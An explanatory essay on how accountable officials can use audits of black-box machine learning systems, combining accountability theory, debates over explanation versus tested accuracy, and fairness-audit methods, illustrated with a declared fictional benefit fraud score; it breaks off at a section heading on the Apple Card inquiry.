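# Auditing Black-Box Machine Learning Systems for Accountable Officials

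## What must an accountable official know about a model that cannot be fully explained?

A machine learning model is software that follows rules derived from past examples rather than written out by a programmer. It takes in facts about a person or a case and returns an output, such as a score or a category. Police forces, courts, welfare offices, banks and employers use these outputs when they decide whom to investigate, pay, lend to or hire. Busuioc (2020) observes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that in government the output usually goes to a member of staff, who then makes the decision.

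Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that people can observe the inputs and outputs but the workings are secret, too complex to follow, or both. An accountable official, such as a minister or the head of an agency or a bank, must by law or office answer to a parliament, court, regulator or board for decisions made with a system. Few such officials could inspect a model themselves, and many have no permission to try. They can often get an audit, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes as a systematic evaluation, often against criteria fixed in advance. How far an audit can replace an explanation depends on what the official has to answer for, and to whom.

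### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, which his agents listed in the Domesday Books. Now authorities must account to citizens instead. Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

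Bovens's definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. An agency that publishes a description of its model online has been transparent, but no particular body has to examine the description or question anyone about it. Bovens also requires that consequences be at least possible. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress.

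On this definition, officials must explain their own conduct. A minister who bought a model, arranged for tests, limited its use and watched the results can explain and defend those actions even if nobody can trace the model's arithmetic, so an audit can support accountability. Busuioc, who builds on the same definition, gives audits a smaller role. She welcomes independent testing and certification but holds that high-stakes public decisions also require the rationale of the individual decision, because people who cannot learn the basis of an assessment cannot contest it. The disagreement mainly concerns these individual decisions. An official questioned by a forum about a purchase can answer from records and test results, but the official's reasons for a decision about one person depend partly on the model.

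Forums also judge conduct by different standards. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and calls the resulting difficulty the problem of many eyes. A court looks for legality and an audit office perhaps for efficiency, so the same conduct can satisfy one and not the other. Forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, since dozens of people may have shaped a policy. They usually respond by questioning whoever is at the top, which is why an agency head ends up answering for a model that somebody else built.

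### An invented example: the fraud score

This example and its figures are fictional. A national agency pays housing benefit and receives 200,000 new claims a year. A private vendor offers a model that scores each claim's fraud risk from 0 to 100. Claims that score 80 or more, about 10,000 a year, go to an investigator, who can hold up payment while checking them. The vendor trained the model on the agency's past investigations, keeps the model's workings secret under the contract, and replaces it with a retrained version every three months. According to the vendor's test report, 30 of every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. The agency can only submit claims and read the scores. The agency head must decide whether to approve the system.

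The accountable official is an actor who owes an account to a parliamentary committee or a court. She is also the forum to which the vendor and her own technical staff answer, and she can question their claims about the model, reject their answers or end the contract. Bovens describes the same double role in the chain from voters through parliament and ministers to civil servants, where everyone except those at the two ends is both actor and forum. She needs assurance from the vendor and her staff, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim about the system without having checked it herself.

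An audit can serve one of these relations and fail the other. If an auditor draws a fresh sample and confirms the figure of 30 in 100, the agency head has good reason to believe the vendor but still cannot tell a claimant why the rent money stopped. If an auditor publishes figures showing that the score flags men and women at similar rates, a committee worried about sex discrimination may be satisfied, but the agency head still does not know how next quarter's version will behave.

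Officials remain responsible for a model after signing a contract with its vendor. Busuioc argues that managers who adopt a tool must demand one that lets them meet their duties to citizens, and must ensure independent vetting and continued monitoring. She also warns that a public body with a proprietary model depends on the vendor to report malfunctions truthfully, even though malfunctions hurt the vendor's finances and reputation.

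### Where the opacity comes from

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) summarises Jenna Burrell's 2016 analysis, which identifies three sources of opacity. Companies conceal how a system works to protect commercial interests. People without technical training cannot follow it. And the mathematics of machine learning fits human reasoning so poorly that even trained people cannot follow some models. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the law professor Simon Chesterman makes a similar division and proposes a remedy for each part. He argues that a court order can overcome secrecy and that expert advice can help when a system is hard to understand. For models that are opaque by nature, the choices he gives are to find new forms of explanation, accept that some decisions have no explanation, or refuse to let a machine make the decision.

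The fraud score has all three kinds. The secrecy is the vendor's choice, and vendors and agencies usually defend such secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the model or that claimants would use what they learned to get money they are not due. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that either reason can be genuine but add that both are convenient for a decision-maker with something to hide. They treat those who build and use such systems as agents of the public whose interests may differ from the public's, and conclude that nobody should take a claim that secrecy is needed at face value. Disclosure also does not have to reach everyone or cover everything. The vendor could keep its code private and still disclose error rates, overall and by group, which reveal neither the trade secret nor how to game the score. On systems that governments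 buy with public funds, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* argues that vendors who withhold validation and error data prevent the detection of harmful flaws and give the public nothing in return.

A model can be opaque because the person using it lacks technical skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that opacity depends on the user as well as the system, so an engineer can understand a model that the official who signs for it does not. The agency head can hire experts to help with this kind of opacity.

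Complexity is harder to fix. A neural network, the type of model behind most recent progress in AI, passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which combines results from the layer before. Busuioc describes networks with hundreds of layers and millions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly each signal counts. The patterns that form inside may not match anything a person would recognise, and publishing the code would not make them recognisable. However, *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2017) notes that many systems in use are much simpler. A complicated model is also not always a better one. Busuioc reports research in which models with two or three inputs performed as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by American courts that has 137 inputs. So when a vendor says that nobody can explain its model, the agency head has reason to ask whether the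 task needed such a model.

Cobbe and colleagues add a more ordinary source of opacity, which they call unwitting opacity, where nobody thought to write things down. For example, if someone chose a cut-off of 80 rather than 90 in a meeting without minutes, inspecting the model will not reveal why.

### Explaining a model and explaining a decision

An explanation of a whole model describes which facts generally affect its outputs, how much, and in what combination. An explanation of one decision covers a single result, such as why this claim scored 83. Having one does not guarantee having the other. The agency might learn that frequent changes of address tend to raise scores without learning whether they raised this claimant's. It might also learn that this claimant would have scored 78 with one fewer address, but learn very little from that about the other 199,999 claims.

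*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) uses a further distinction, from Anders Søgaard, between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's internal numbers. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Training opacity is common because a small change in the data, or even in the order of the examples, can alter the finished model. Inference opacity will usually affect an official more, since parliaments and claimants ask about outputs.

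Developers can build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and explain that model instead. Busuioc, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, warns that the imitation is only approximate and may rely on different variables from the original. An interpretable model does not need an imitation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation.

Even a perfect explanation of the score would leave out much of what happened to the claimant. Cobbe and colleagues stress that faults often begin outside the model, in the purpose it serves or the assumptions of the people who use it. An investigator who saw the score of 83 could have telephoned the claimant but chose to stop the payment. Psychologists have documented automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations, so the presence of a human decision-maker does not show that anyone exercised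 judgement.

### Audits, auditors and access

An output audit judges a system against set criteria using only its inputs and outputs. A system audit also covers data, documents, controls, people and sometimes the model's internals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction under other names. Its "bias audit" tests one hypothesis, for instance that a system treats people differently by race. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran labelled photographs through three companies' facial analysis services and found that the services misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. They did not need the companies' cooperation. The result of a bias audit covers only what was tested, so a system that passes on gender may still fail on disability or age. The Institute's "regulatory inspection" examines a whole system in its setting, and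 needs cooperation or legal powers.

Audits also differ in timing. A retrospective audit of the fraud score would examine last year's flagged claims, while a prospective one could test the score on made-up claims before launch.

An auditor's options depend on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs to the system and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the internals, such as the weights and the activations (the values that pass between units as the model runs). Outside-the-box access means access to documents, data, code and staff, from which the auditor can learn how people built the system and how they use it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same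 training data or the same procedure can yield models that behave quite differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model to learn how the one the agency bought behaves. They concede that auditors cannot learn about the developers' intentions or working practices from queries.

Cen and Alur also sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit. An external auditor is independent but is paid by that organisation. A third-party auditor has no such tie, and may be a regulator, a journalist or a charity. The vendor's test report is internal work. A consultancy that the vendor pays would be external, and a state audit office with its own powers would be a third party. If the agency hired a consultancy to test the score, the consultancy would be a third party to the vendor but external to the agency, which matters if the agency wants a favourable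 result.

### Four claims behind a signature

Before she signs, the agency head needs to know what she is asserting, what evidence supports it, and who checked that evidence. She doesn't need to know the model's arithmetic. Her approval may commit her to four different claims.

1. *The system performs well enough overall.* Thirty frauds in every 100 flags means 3,000 found in a year, and 7,000 investigations of people who had committed none. Whether that is good enough depends on how well investigators did without the score, how much fraud it misses, and what an investigation costs an honest household.
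2. *It treats groups lawfully.* The overall figure could hold while most of the mistaken flags fall on one nationality. Someone has to count by group, and the law settles which differences matter.
3. *The system in use is the one that was tested.* The vendor replaces the model every three months. A report on January's version is evidence about April's only if someone can show how the two are related.
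4. *The decision in a particular case is justified.* A claimant whose payment has stopped wants to know what in *her* file warranted it.

Evidence for one claim about the model may not support the others. The gap is widest between overall performance and a single case, because a success rate describes a large set of cases and the claimant is asking about one. In this example, the vendor's own figure is 30 frauds in every 100 flags, so a flagged claimant is more likely to be innocent than not. The flag may be enough reason for an investigator to open the file, but the investigator would need to find evidence in the file to stop the payment.

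## Why might tested results stand in for an explanation?

The agency head in the invented example has a test report on the fraud score but no account of how the score works. Doctors, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have long argued about whether such a report can replace an explanation, though mostly about other machines. The four main arguments that it can each have some merit, but none justifies stopping a claimant's rent money based on a score.

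### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribe lithium although neither they nor medical researchers can explain why it works. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses such cases against a common view of computer advice in medicine. On that view accuracy is not enough, and the system or the expert who relies on it must also show how a recommendation follows from causal knowledge of the field. His argument runs roughly like this:

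1. Doctors may rely on a treatment once good evidence shows that it works, even if nobody knows how.
2. Good evidence can show in the same way that a model's outputs are accurate, even if nobody knows how the model reaches them.
3. So doctors may rely on a model once good evidence shows that its outputs are accurate.

*"Just" accuracy?* quotes London as calling opaque decisions "commonplace in medicine". According to *Diffused responsibility*, he would put validation ahead of explainability and thinks that interpretability can itself deceive or do harm in some situations.

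The second premise is weaker. Drug trials usually assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so if one group fares better, the drug is probably the reason. The vendor of the fraud score counted frauds among flagged claims but had no comparison group. If investigators who rely on experience find 25 frauds in every 100 claims they pick, the score's 30 is a modest improvement, and if they find 5, it is a large one. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas the vendor replaces its model every three months. Fraudsters may change their behaviour once they work out what gets a claim flagged, but bipolar disorder does not adapt to lithium in this way. Doctors also keep checking patients' blood throughout treatment.

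An agency could test a model the way medicines are tested, by randomly assigning half its claims to the old method and half to the score, leaving the tested version unchanged, and continuing to count errors afterwards. The analogy with medicine therefore supports relying on a model that has passed a proper trial, but the vendor's report doesn't describe such a trial.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, objects even to reliable models, arguing that doctors who cannot explain a decision give their patients less effective and less respectful care. He would still let doctors use a black box when a patient's situation is dire, or as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, when they can confirm its advice independently. The fraud score fits the second exception if an investigator treats a flag as a suggestion and checks the file, but not if the flag itself stops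 the payment.

Treating people also differs from choosing among them. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient on lithium mostly wants the drug to work, but someone who loses a place in a queue to another patient has a grievance that the system's accuracy may not resolve. A claimant whose benefit stops is in much the same position.

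### A record of being right

London's argument about treatments is one case of a wider argument about knowledge. Reliabilist philosophers hold that people can have good grounds for a belief because it came from a process that is usually right, even if they can't say how the process works. Most people who trust a thermometer, for example, know very little about how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply this idea to computers under the name computational reliabilism. If a reliable process gives its users good grounds to believe its outputs, and tests can show that a model is reliable, then the agency head has good grounds to believe a well-tested model's outputs even without an explanation.

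A tested record is harder to apply to a single claimant. Suppose a fraud score were right about 95 of every 100 claims it flagged. In a year with 10,000 flags, 9,500 would be frauds. Now suppose that 500 of the flags fell on seasonal workers, whose incomes vary, and that only 250 of those were frauds. A flag would then be right half the time for seasonal workers and about 97 times in 100 for everyone else. An investigator with a seasonal worker's file should use the lower figure, if the agency has it. But this claimant may also have three children, a new address and a recent divorce. More testing can give the agency narrower categories, but at some point it will have no record for people just like her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

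A reliabilist can reply that every decision under uncertainty has this problem, including human ones, and that the investigator still has good grounds for a belief of suitable strength, such as that the claim is probably fraudulent. That seems right about belief. But the claimant may be able to show that her income jumped because of the harvest, and a success rate gives her no reason she can rebut. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a similar problem in disputes over whether to stop treatment. The paper suggests that a more accurate prediction may make up for a lack of transparency. But it also reports that these disputes often arise because people do not know whether doctors are withdrawing treatment because it is futile or to ration it, and a better prediction would not tell them.

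### Human decision-makers are opaque too

John Zerilli and co-authors argue that critics hold machines to a standard they don't apply to people. Parliaments and courts accept decisions by officials, judges and doctors even though they cannot check whether the reasons these people give match what went on in their heads. If people and models don't differ in any relevant way here, demanding to know a model's real workings is a double standard.

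*AI in Cardiac Imaging* supports the first premise. It observes that the human brain is itself a black box and that people explain their decisions by rationalising them afterwards, so medicine has dealt with black-box decisions for millennia. *Diffused responsibility* reports London's related view that the demand for explainable models may encourage a mistaken belief that doctors decide more consistently, or more explicably, than machines do.

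*AI in Cardiac Imaging* also notes a relevant difference, that patients can have a conversation with a doctor. A claimant can ask the investigator whether the three changes of address mattered, explain that she was fleeing a violent partner, and perhaps change his mind. The model will still return 83 if she resubmits the same facts.

The law professor Katherine Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), thinks the double-standard argument misunderstands the purpose of giving reasons. The law requires officials to give reasons because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects those reasons to be an accurate report of the officials' thoughts. Officials who must write down a justification tend to notice the gaps in it, and if they expect outsiders to read it, they have a motive to make decisions they can defend. The written reasons also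 give a reviewer something to test. Many decisions come from institutions, so there is no single person's thinking to report.

So the argument works against anyone who insists on seeing a model's true inner workings before trusting it, since nobody asks that of people. But it does not excuse an agency from giving reasons, because under the human standard someone would still have to justify stopping the payment and defend that justification when the claimant objected. A person who can do this may predict fraud less accurately than the model, so an agency may reasonably want both the person and the model.

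### Understanding a system through its purpose and design

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly beyond understanding. People can understand a system through its makers' goals, methods and rejected alternatives, or through its inputs, outputs and effects on people, without following the arithmetic. Kroll reasons that people build software for a purpose and decide that it suits that purpose before they use it. Whoever makes that decision has grounds for it, good or bad, which an overseer can demand and test. Kroll calls it malpractice for an organisation to apply a learning technique to data without asking what the results should capture.

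Kroll is also wary of explanations. A system that produces a reason for every output also produces reasons for its wrong ones, and because people tend to believe machines, a plausible reason can make a mistake harder to catch. He prefers careful validation and a record of the assumptions and choices behind the system. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended.

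This is an argument for much more than an audit of outputs. Kroll admits that reviewers generally cannot get the system design records they need. He and several co-authors have proposed cryptographic proofs for systems that stay closed. He also admits that audits are never guaranteed to uncover a system's mechanism, though they can often reveal harm or unexpected behaviour.

In one of Kroll's own examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. If the correlation were strong, a test on past borrowers would favour a model that used it. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But they can reject it for that reason only if they know it uses clothing. They could find this in a list of the model's inputs, or they could suspect it and check whether changing the clothing changes the score. Without the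 list or the suspicion, they would see an accurate model and approve it.

### Reasons for the rule as well as the case

Strandburg describes a similar case involving pneumonia. A neural network that sorted pneumonia patients by risk performed very well in validation tests. From the same data, the researchers also built a less accurate model that people could read, and they found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had routinely put these patients in intensive care, where they did well, and both models had only those good outcomes to learn from. The doctors and data scientists on the project could have foreseen this but didn't. Strandburg presumes that the network had the same fault, and the researchers worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that did not appear in the readable model.

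She adds that the researchers could not have detected the fault in the network. That seems too strong, because anyone able to query it could have entered the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the results. The researchers did not think to test the effect of asthma until they saw it in the readable model.

The example is part of Strandburg's larger argument about the people who set the criteria for decisions, whereas most writers on explanation focus on the people those decisions affect. When an agency writes a rule in words, readers can think of awkward cases and see how the rule would treat them before anyone applies it. If the rule is "investigate every claim that the model scores at 80 or more", the agency has adopted the model's scoring criteria without any of its staff having read them.

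Staff also have difficulty applying the criterion when they don't know what it takes into account. Strandburg notes that officials can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing the basis for it, because nothing else counts above the limit, but a judge considering whether to depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account. An investigator who has a score of 83 and a letter about the claimant's divorce is in the judge's position. The score may or may not already reflect the change of household, and if it does, the letter adds little.

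Strandburg does not conclude that public bodies should give up such models. An agency can explain a great deal about one:

- which part of the decision the model covers, and which part it leaves to staff
- what outcome it predicts, and what that outcome stands in for
- which facts it uses
- how staff should combine its output with everything else they know

The agency can also record where the training data came from and how the tests turned out. Strandburg thinks all this may be enough to hold the rule's authors to account, partly because it includes the most important information they have. She does not think it is enough to predict how the model will treat unusual cases. She sees whether the model is worth that loss as a value judgement for those who set the system's goals, including the public where appropriate.

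### Whether the task needed a black box

Cynthia Rudin, on whose work Busuioc draws, thinks that an interpretable model is usually available for high-stakes decisions, so the choice is not only between an opaque model and no model. If the interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one, an agency needs test results to stand in for an explanation only because it chose to buy the opaque model.

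Busuioc recommends that public bodies favor interpretable models. When she wrote in 2020, most jurisdictions did not require vendors to use such models, or even to explain the ones they sold for public use.

It is harder to say how often an interpretable model performs as well as a black box. The best-known evidence is that much smaller models matched COMPAS, the court risk score, but that is one product, and perhaps an easy one to match. Busuioc acknowledges that people have generally regarded simpler models as less powerful, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a report on two citizens' juries, starts from the possibility that more explainable systems are less accurate. It probably depends on the task. A few recorded facts about a defendant may contain most of what anyone can predict from the file, but it is hard to imagine a rule with three inputs that could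 read a medical scan.

### What a ban on complex models would cost

Figures for consumer credit favour the complex model. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat the problem as one of delegation. A regulator (the principal) oversees a lender (the agent), which builds a model to predict whether applicants will repay. The lender wants the most accurate predictions, but the regulator has a slightly different goal, such as a smaller gap between racial groups. She cannot understand the whole model, so she relies on a linear regression that summarises how the scores vary with a few chosen variables. In principle she could calculate this regression from applicants' data and their scores, without looking inside the model.

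She can then allow only models so simple that the summary describes them completely, which gives her full control. Or she can allow any model whose summary coefficients match the ones she sets. Under this second policy, the lender follows her instructions on whatever the summary covers and decides the rest itself.

Write *f*<sub>L</sub> for the predictions that the lender would choose, *f*<sub>R</sub> for those that the regulator would choose, and *s* for the variables in the summary. When the two want different predictions for the same applicants, the second policy serves the regulator better exactly when

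min E[(*f*<sub>L</sub> − *f*<sub>R</sub> − *b*·*s*)²] < min E[(*f*<sub>R</sub> − *b*·*s*)²]

Here E means the average over applicants, and each side uses the coefficients *b* that minimise it. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and on which the lender gets its own way. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal predictions that a simple model would miss. A rule that allows only transparent models is therefore inefficient unless the disagreement is harder to summarise than the prediction task itself. That would usually take a severe conflict of interest, or a task so easy that a simple model loses little. Predicting reoffending may be that easy, if the small models match COMPAS.

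A hospital and a software vendor may care about different mixes of patients and still agree on how ill each patient is likely to be. With enough data, a complex model can predict well for every kind of patient, but a simple one has to predict less well for some in order to predict better for others. The vendor would choose the compromise that best fits its own sample.

The regulator also has to decide which variables the summary should cover. Many explanation tools pick the ones that best describe a model's overall behaviour, and Blattner and colleagues show that this is generally the wrong choice. In one example, a manager scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. Half the applicants have degrees and fewer have gaps, so if both matter equally to the prediction, a general summary will concentrate on degrees. But if the company fears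 that using gaps disadvantages women, it needs a summary based on gaps, even though that would describe the scores less well overall. The best variables for examining disparities between groups are those that best predict group membership.

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit files, with 518 variables, of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted whether a cardholder would default within two years. The simple models and the summaries each used five variables. The researchers estimated ethnicity from names and addresses but did not let the models use it. They assumed the lender would approve everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%, and measured how much more often it would approve majority applicants than minority ones.

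| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary constrained | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary constrained | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The lender's simple model had an error 18% larger than the unconstrained complex model's and still left a gap of 1.8 points. With a targeted summary, the complex model's error rose by only 10% and the gap nearly disappeared. The regulator's simple model did slightly better on one measure, the average difference in scores between the groups (3.5 points against 4.0), but had the largest error of all.

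In a second exercise, the regulator cared about how well the model would predict in a recession. The complex model with a targeted summary again beat both simple models on this measure. In good times, though, it had a larger error than the lender's simple model (0.125 against 0.104), so the lender might not have welcomed it.

Rudin could still be right despite these figures, because the simple models were linear regressions on five variables, and a better-designed interpretable model might close much of the gap. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data well enough to set the right coefficients. She could instead fine lenders whose models turn out badly, but results come late, and a wave of defaults may be due to bad luck.

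The regulator must also know in advance which problem to test for. If she is worried about race, she can choose variables that track race. The pneumonia researchers would have had to choose asthma as a variable, and they did not think of it until they had a model they could read.

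## How is an audit of outputs carried out?

Because an auditor has to know in advance what to test for, much of the work comes before any testing. To check whether the score treats two groups of claimants alike, an auditor would go through roughly these steps:

1. *State the claim.* "The score is fair" is too vague to test. "The score flags claimants from groups A and B at similar rates" could turn out to be false, so an auditor can test it.
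2. *Choose a measure and a tolerance.* The auditor might subtract one group's flag rate from the other's and accept a difference of up to one percentage point. How much to accept is a question of law and policy, so the agency head should settle it rather than leave it to a statistician.
3. *Choose the cases.* These can be last year's claims, or claims that the auditor makes up.
4. *Run the cases or collect the results.* The auditor notes which version of the model produced each score and which cut-off applied.
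5. *Compare.* The auditor calculates the measure, allows for chance, and sets the result against the tolerance.
6. *Report.* Readers need the result, the version tested, the cases left out and any other measures the auditor tried.

The order matters. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the figures can often find one that suits the client.

### Two results from the same flags

Suppose the auditor takes 4,000 recent claims from each group and counts the flags.

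| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 (5.0%) | 280 (7.0%) | 1.4 |
| Not flagged | 3,800 (95.0%) | 3,720 (93.0%) | 0.979 |

The rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a given output. Here it is 2.0 percentage points, which is over the auditor's tolerance. At that gap, 50,000 claims from group B would lead to 1,000 more investigations than 50,000 claims from group A.

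The impact ratio is one group's rate of receiving a favourable output divided by the rate of the group that receives it most often. For a claimant the favourable output is no flag, so group B's impact ratio is 93.0 ÷ 95.0, or 0.979. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American employers have long used. Under this rule, if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, the employer may be discriminating and someone should investigate further; group B's ratio is well above that threshold.

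Yet the score flags group B 1.4 times as often as group A. If the auditor applied the four-fifths test to flags instead, group A's rate would be 0.714 of group B's, and the score would fail. Both calculations use the same claims and flags and differ only in the outcome chosen.

When flags are rare, most people in both groups are not flagged, so the impact ratio, which compares the unflagged rates, stays close to 1. If the score flagged 5% of group A, it would have to flag 24% of group B, nearly five times the rate, before the ratio fell to 0.8. The ratio suits hiring better, where the favourable output is usually the rare one. For a rare burden such as a fraud investigation, the agency head should ask for the two flag rates, from which she can work out any of the other figures. A vendor could accurately report only "0.979", which would not show her how much more often one group is flagged.

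None of these figures shows why the rates differ. Group B might commit more fraud, or the score might depend on something harmless that is more common in group B. What the auditor can learn about the cause depends on the cases.

### Records, matched pairs and invented claims

Records of real decisions show what happened to the actual mix of people who applied. They can also show what staff did after the system flagged a case, which querying the model can't reveal. But the two groups being compared differ in many ways, so a difference in their outcomes has many possible causes. The auditor must also know who belongs to which group, and agencies often don't ask people for this information. Researchers sometimes estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did with their credit files, but New York City forbids this in the audits it requires of hiring software.

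A matched pair is two cases that differ in only one attribute, such as the same claim submitted under two nationalities. If the scores differ, and repeating the same claim always gives the same score, the nationality must be the reason. Cen and Alur consider this a main advantage of black-box access, because the result can't be attributed to anything but the system. But if the vendor left nationality out of the model's inputs, the two scores will match no matter how the model uses the claimant's address or first language. Pairs of real people are even weaker evidence, because two people never differ in only one attribute.

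The auditor can also invent whole claims, such as one from a fruit picker whose income triples in August or a woman who has moved three times to escape a violent partner, and see how the system scores them. Records may contain very few such people, and before launch they contain none. Cen and Alur add that a black-box test does not depend on how the developer built the system, so the auditor could run the same invented claims through every quarterly version and look for changes. She cannot learn from invented claims how often such people apply, and a carelessly invented claim may combine facts that would not occur together in any real person's case.

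An auditor with enough time would use all three methods. If the records showed a two-point gap between nationalities, the auditor could use matched pairs to test whether nationality itself caused it, and invented claims to test a suspicion about seasonal work.

### Removing a feature's trace

Pairs fail when a model uses a proxy, an input that carries information about an attribute the model never receives. In the American practice of redlining, lenders left race out of their decisions on housing loans but used the applicant's zip code, which closely tracked race in segregated cities. According to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois now prohibits employers' AI tools from using zip codes as proxies. Many other inputs can also be proxies, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) mentions graduation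 year, continuous employment and speech patterns in a video interview.

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, devised a test that does not require the auditor to guess which feature is the proxy. They reason that if nobody can predict a person's race from the rest of the file, the rest of the file contains no information about it. So they alter the other features until race can no longer be predicted from them, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

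To remove the trace of group membership from the benefit claims, an auditor would adjust the other features one at a time. If the middle claimant in group A has moved house once in five years and the middle claimant in group B three times, both get a value of two. A claimant who has moved more often than 90% of her own group gets the value halfway between the two groups' 90% marks, and the same rule applies at every other rank. With more than two groups, the auditor would use the median of the groups' values at each rank. Claimants keep their rank within their own group, so the feature still separates frequent movers from people who stay put, but it no longer helps to tell A from B. Adler and colleagues chose this method because it changes the data as little as possible.

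They judge whether the trace has gone by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates within each group. With two groups, blind guessing gives 0.5, so the best available predictor should do little better than that. The influence of feature *i* is then

influence(*i*) = acc(*X*, *Y*, *f*) − acc(*X*<sub>−*i*</sub>, *Y*, *f*)

where *f* is the model, *X* the original data, *X*<sub>−*i*</sub> the data without the trace of *i*, *Y* the true outcomes, and acc the share of cases the model gets right.

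Adler and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in which three features were a number, its double and its negative, and so held the same information. One of their models, a decision tree, used only the first. An older method, which scrambles a feature's values at random, correctly showed that the tree made no direct use of the other two. But removing the trace of either one cut the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%, because this also removed the shared information from the feature that the tree used.

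They also used census records of 48,842 people, from which the models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Scrambling education changed about 2% of a decision tree's outputs, because the file also recorded education as a number, while removing its trace changed 35%. For race, scrambling changed almost nothing and removing the trace changed 8%. Adler and colleagues call the influence of race small, though a lawyer might not. An auditor who relied on scrambling would have missed this influence.

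The test treats each feature separately, so a combination of features may still reveal a person's group, and Adler and colleagues do not claim to remove all influence. The auditor also needs to know each person's group to remove its trace. A large influence is not proof of discrimination. If group B has lower incomes and the score uses income, removing the trace of group membership will change many scores, and someone must still decide whether the score should use income.

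The formula also requires true outcomes. Adler and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing the model's outputs on the altered data with its outputs on the original data. They did this because weak models had given erratic results on a set of 1,000 German credit files, and the comparison made the results smooth enough to rank the features. The benefit agency could use the same method without knowing who had committed fraud, though it would learn only what influences the score, not whether the score is right.

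### Why accuracy is harder to audit

To measure accuracy, an auditor needs to know which claims were fraudulent, but the agency knows this only for claims that somebody investigated. Investigators find 3,000 frauds among the 10,000 flagged claims, and nobody investigates the other 190,000. If the auditor treated all of those 190,000 as honest, the score would appear to catch every fraud.

Investigators can correct this by also checking a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose they check 2,000 and find 20 frauds, or 1%. That suggests about 1,900 frauds among all the unflagged claims, so the score flags 3,000 of 4,900 frauds, or 61%. If they find 80 frauds, the estimate rises to 7,600 and the share flagged falls to 28%. The vendor's figure of 30 frauds per 100 flags is correct in both cases.

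The same gap affects the comparison between groups. Return to the 4,000 claims from each, and suppose that 30% of the flags are right in both groups, which sounds even-handed. Random checks then find fraud in 1% of group A's unflagged claims and 3% of group B's. The auditor can now estimate the following:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among flagged claims | 60 | 84 |
| Estimated frauds among unflagged claims | 38 | 112 |
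| Share of frauds that the score catches | 61% | 43% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 3.6% | 5.2% |

Honest claimants in group B are more likely to face an investigation than those in group A, and dishonest claimants in group B are more likely to go undetected. Neither the flag rates nor the vendor's figure could have shown that the score makes both kinds of error at a higher rate for group B.

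Random checks cost money and bother honest people, so an agency may be reluctant to order them. It can reduce the burden by continuing to pay claims while it checks them. Investigators should not know which files the score flagged, because they may search those files harder and find more. The vendor's training data has the same problem because it came from the agency's past investigations. If investigators used to ignore a certain kind of claim, the model could not learn what fraud looks like in those claims. Lenders have a similar problem because they can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have defaulted.

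### The Apple Card inquiry

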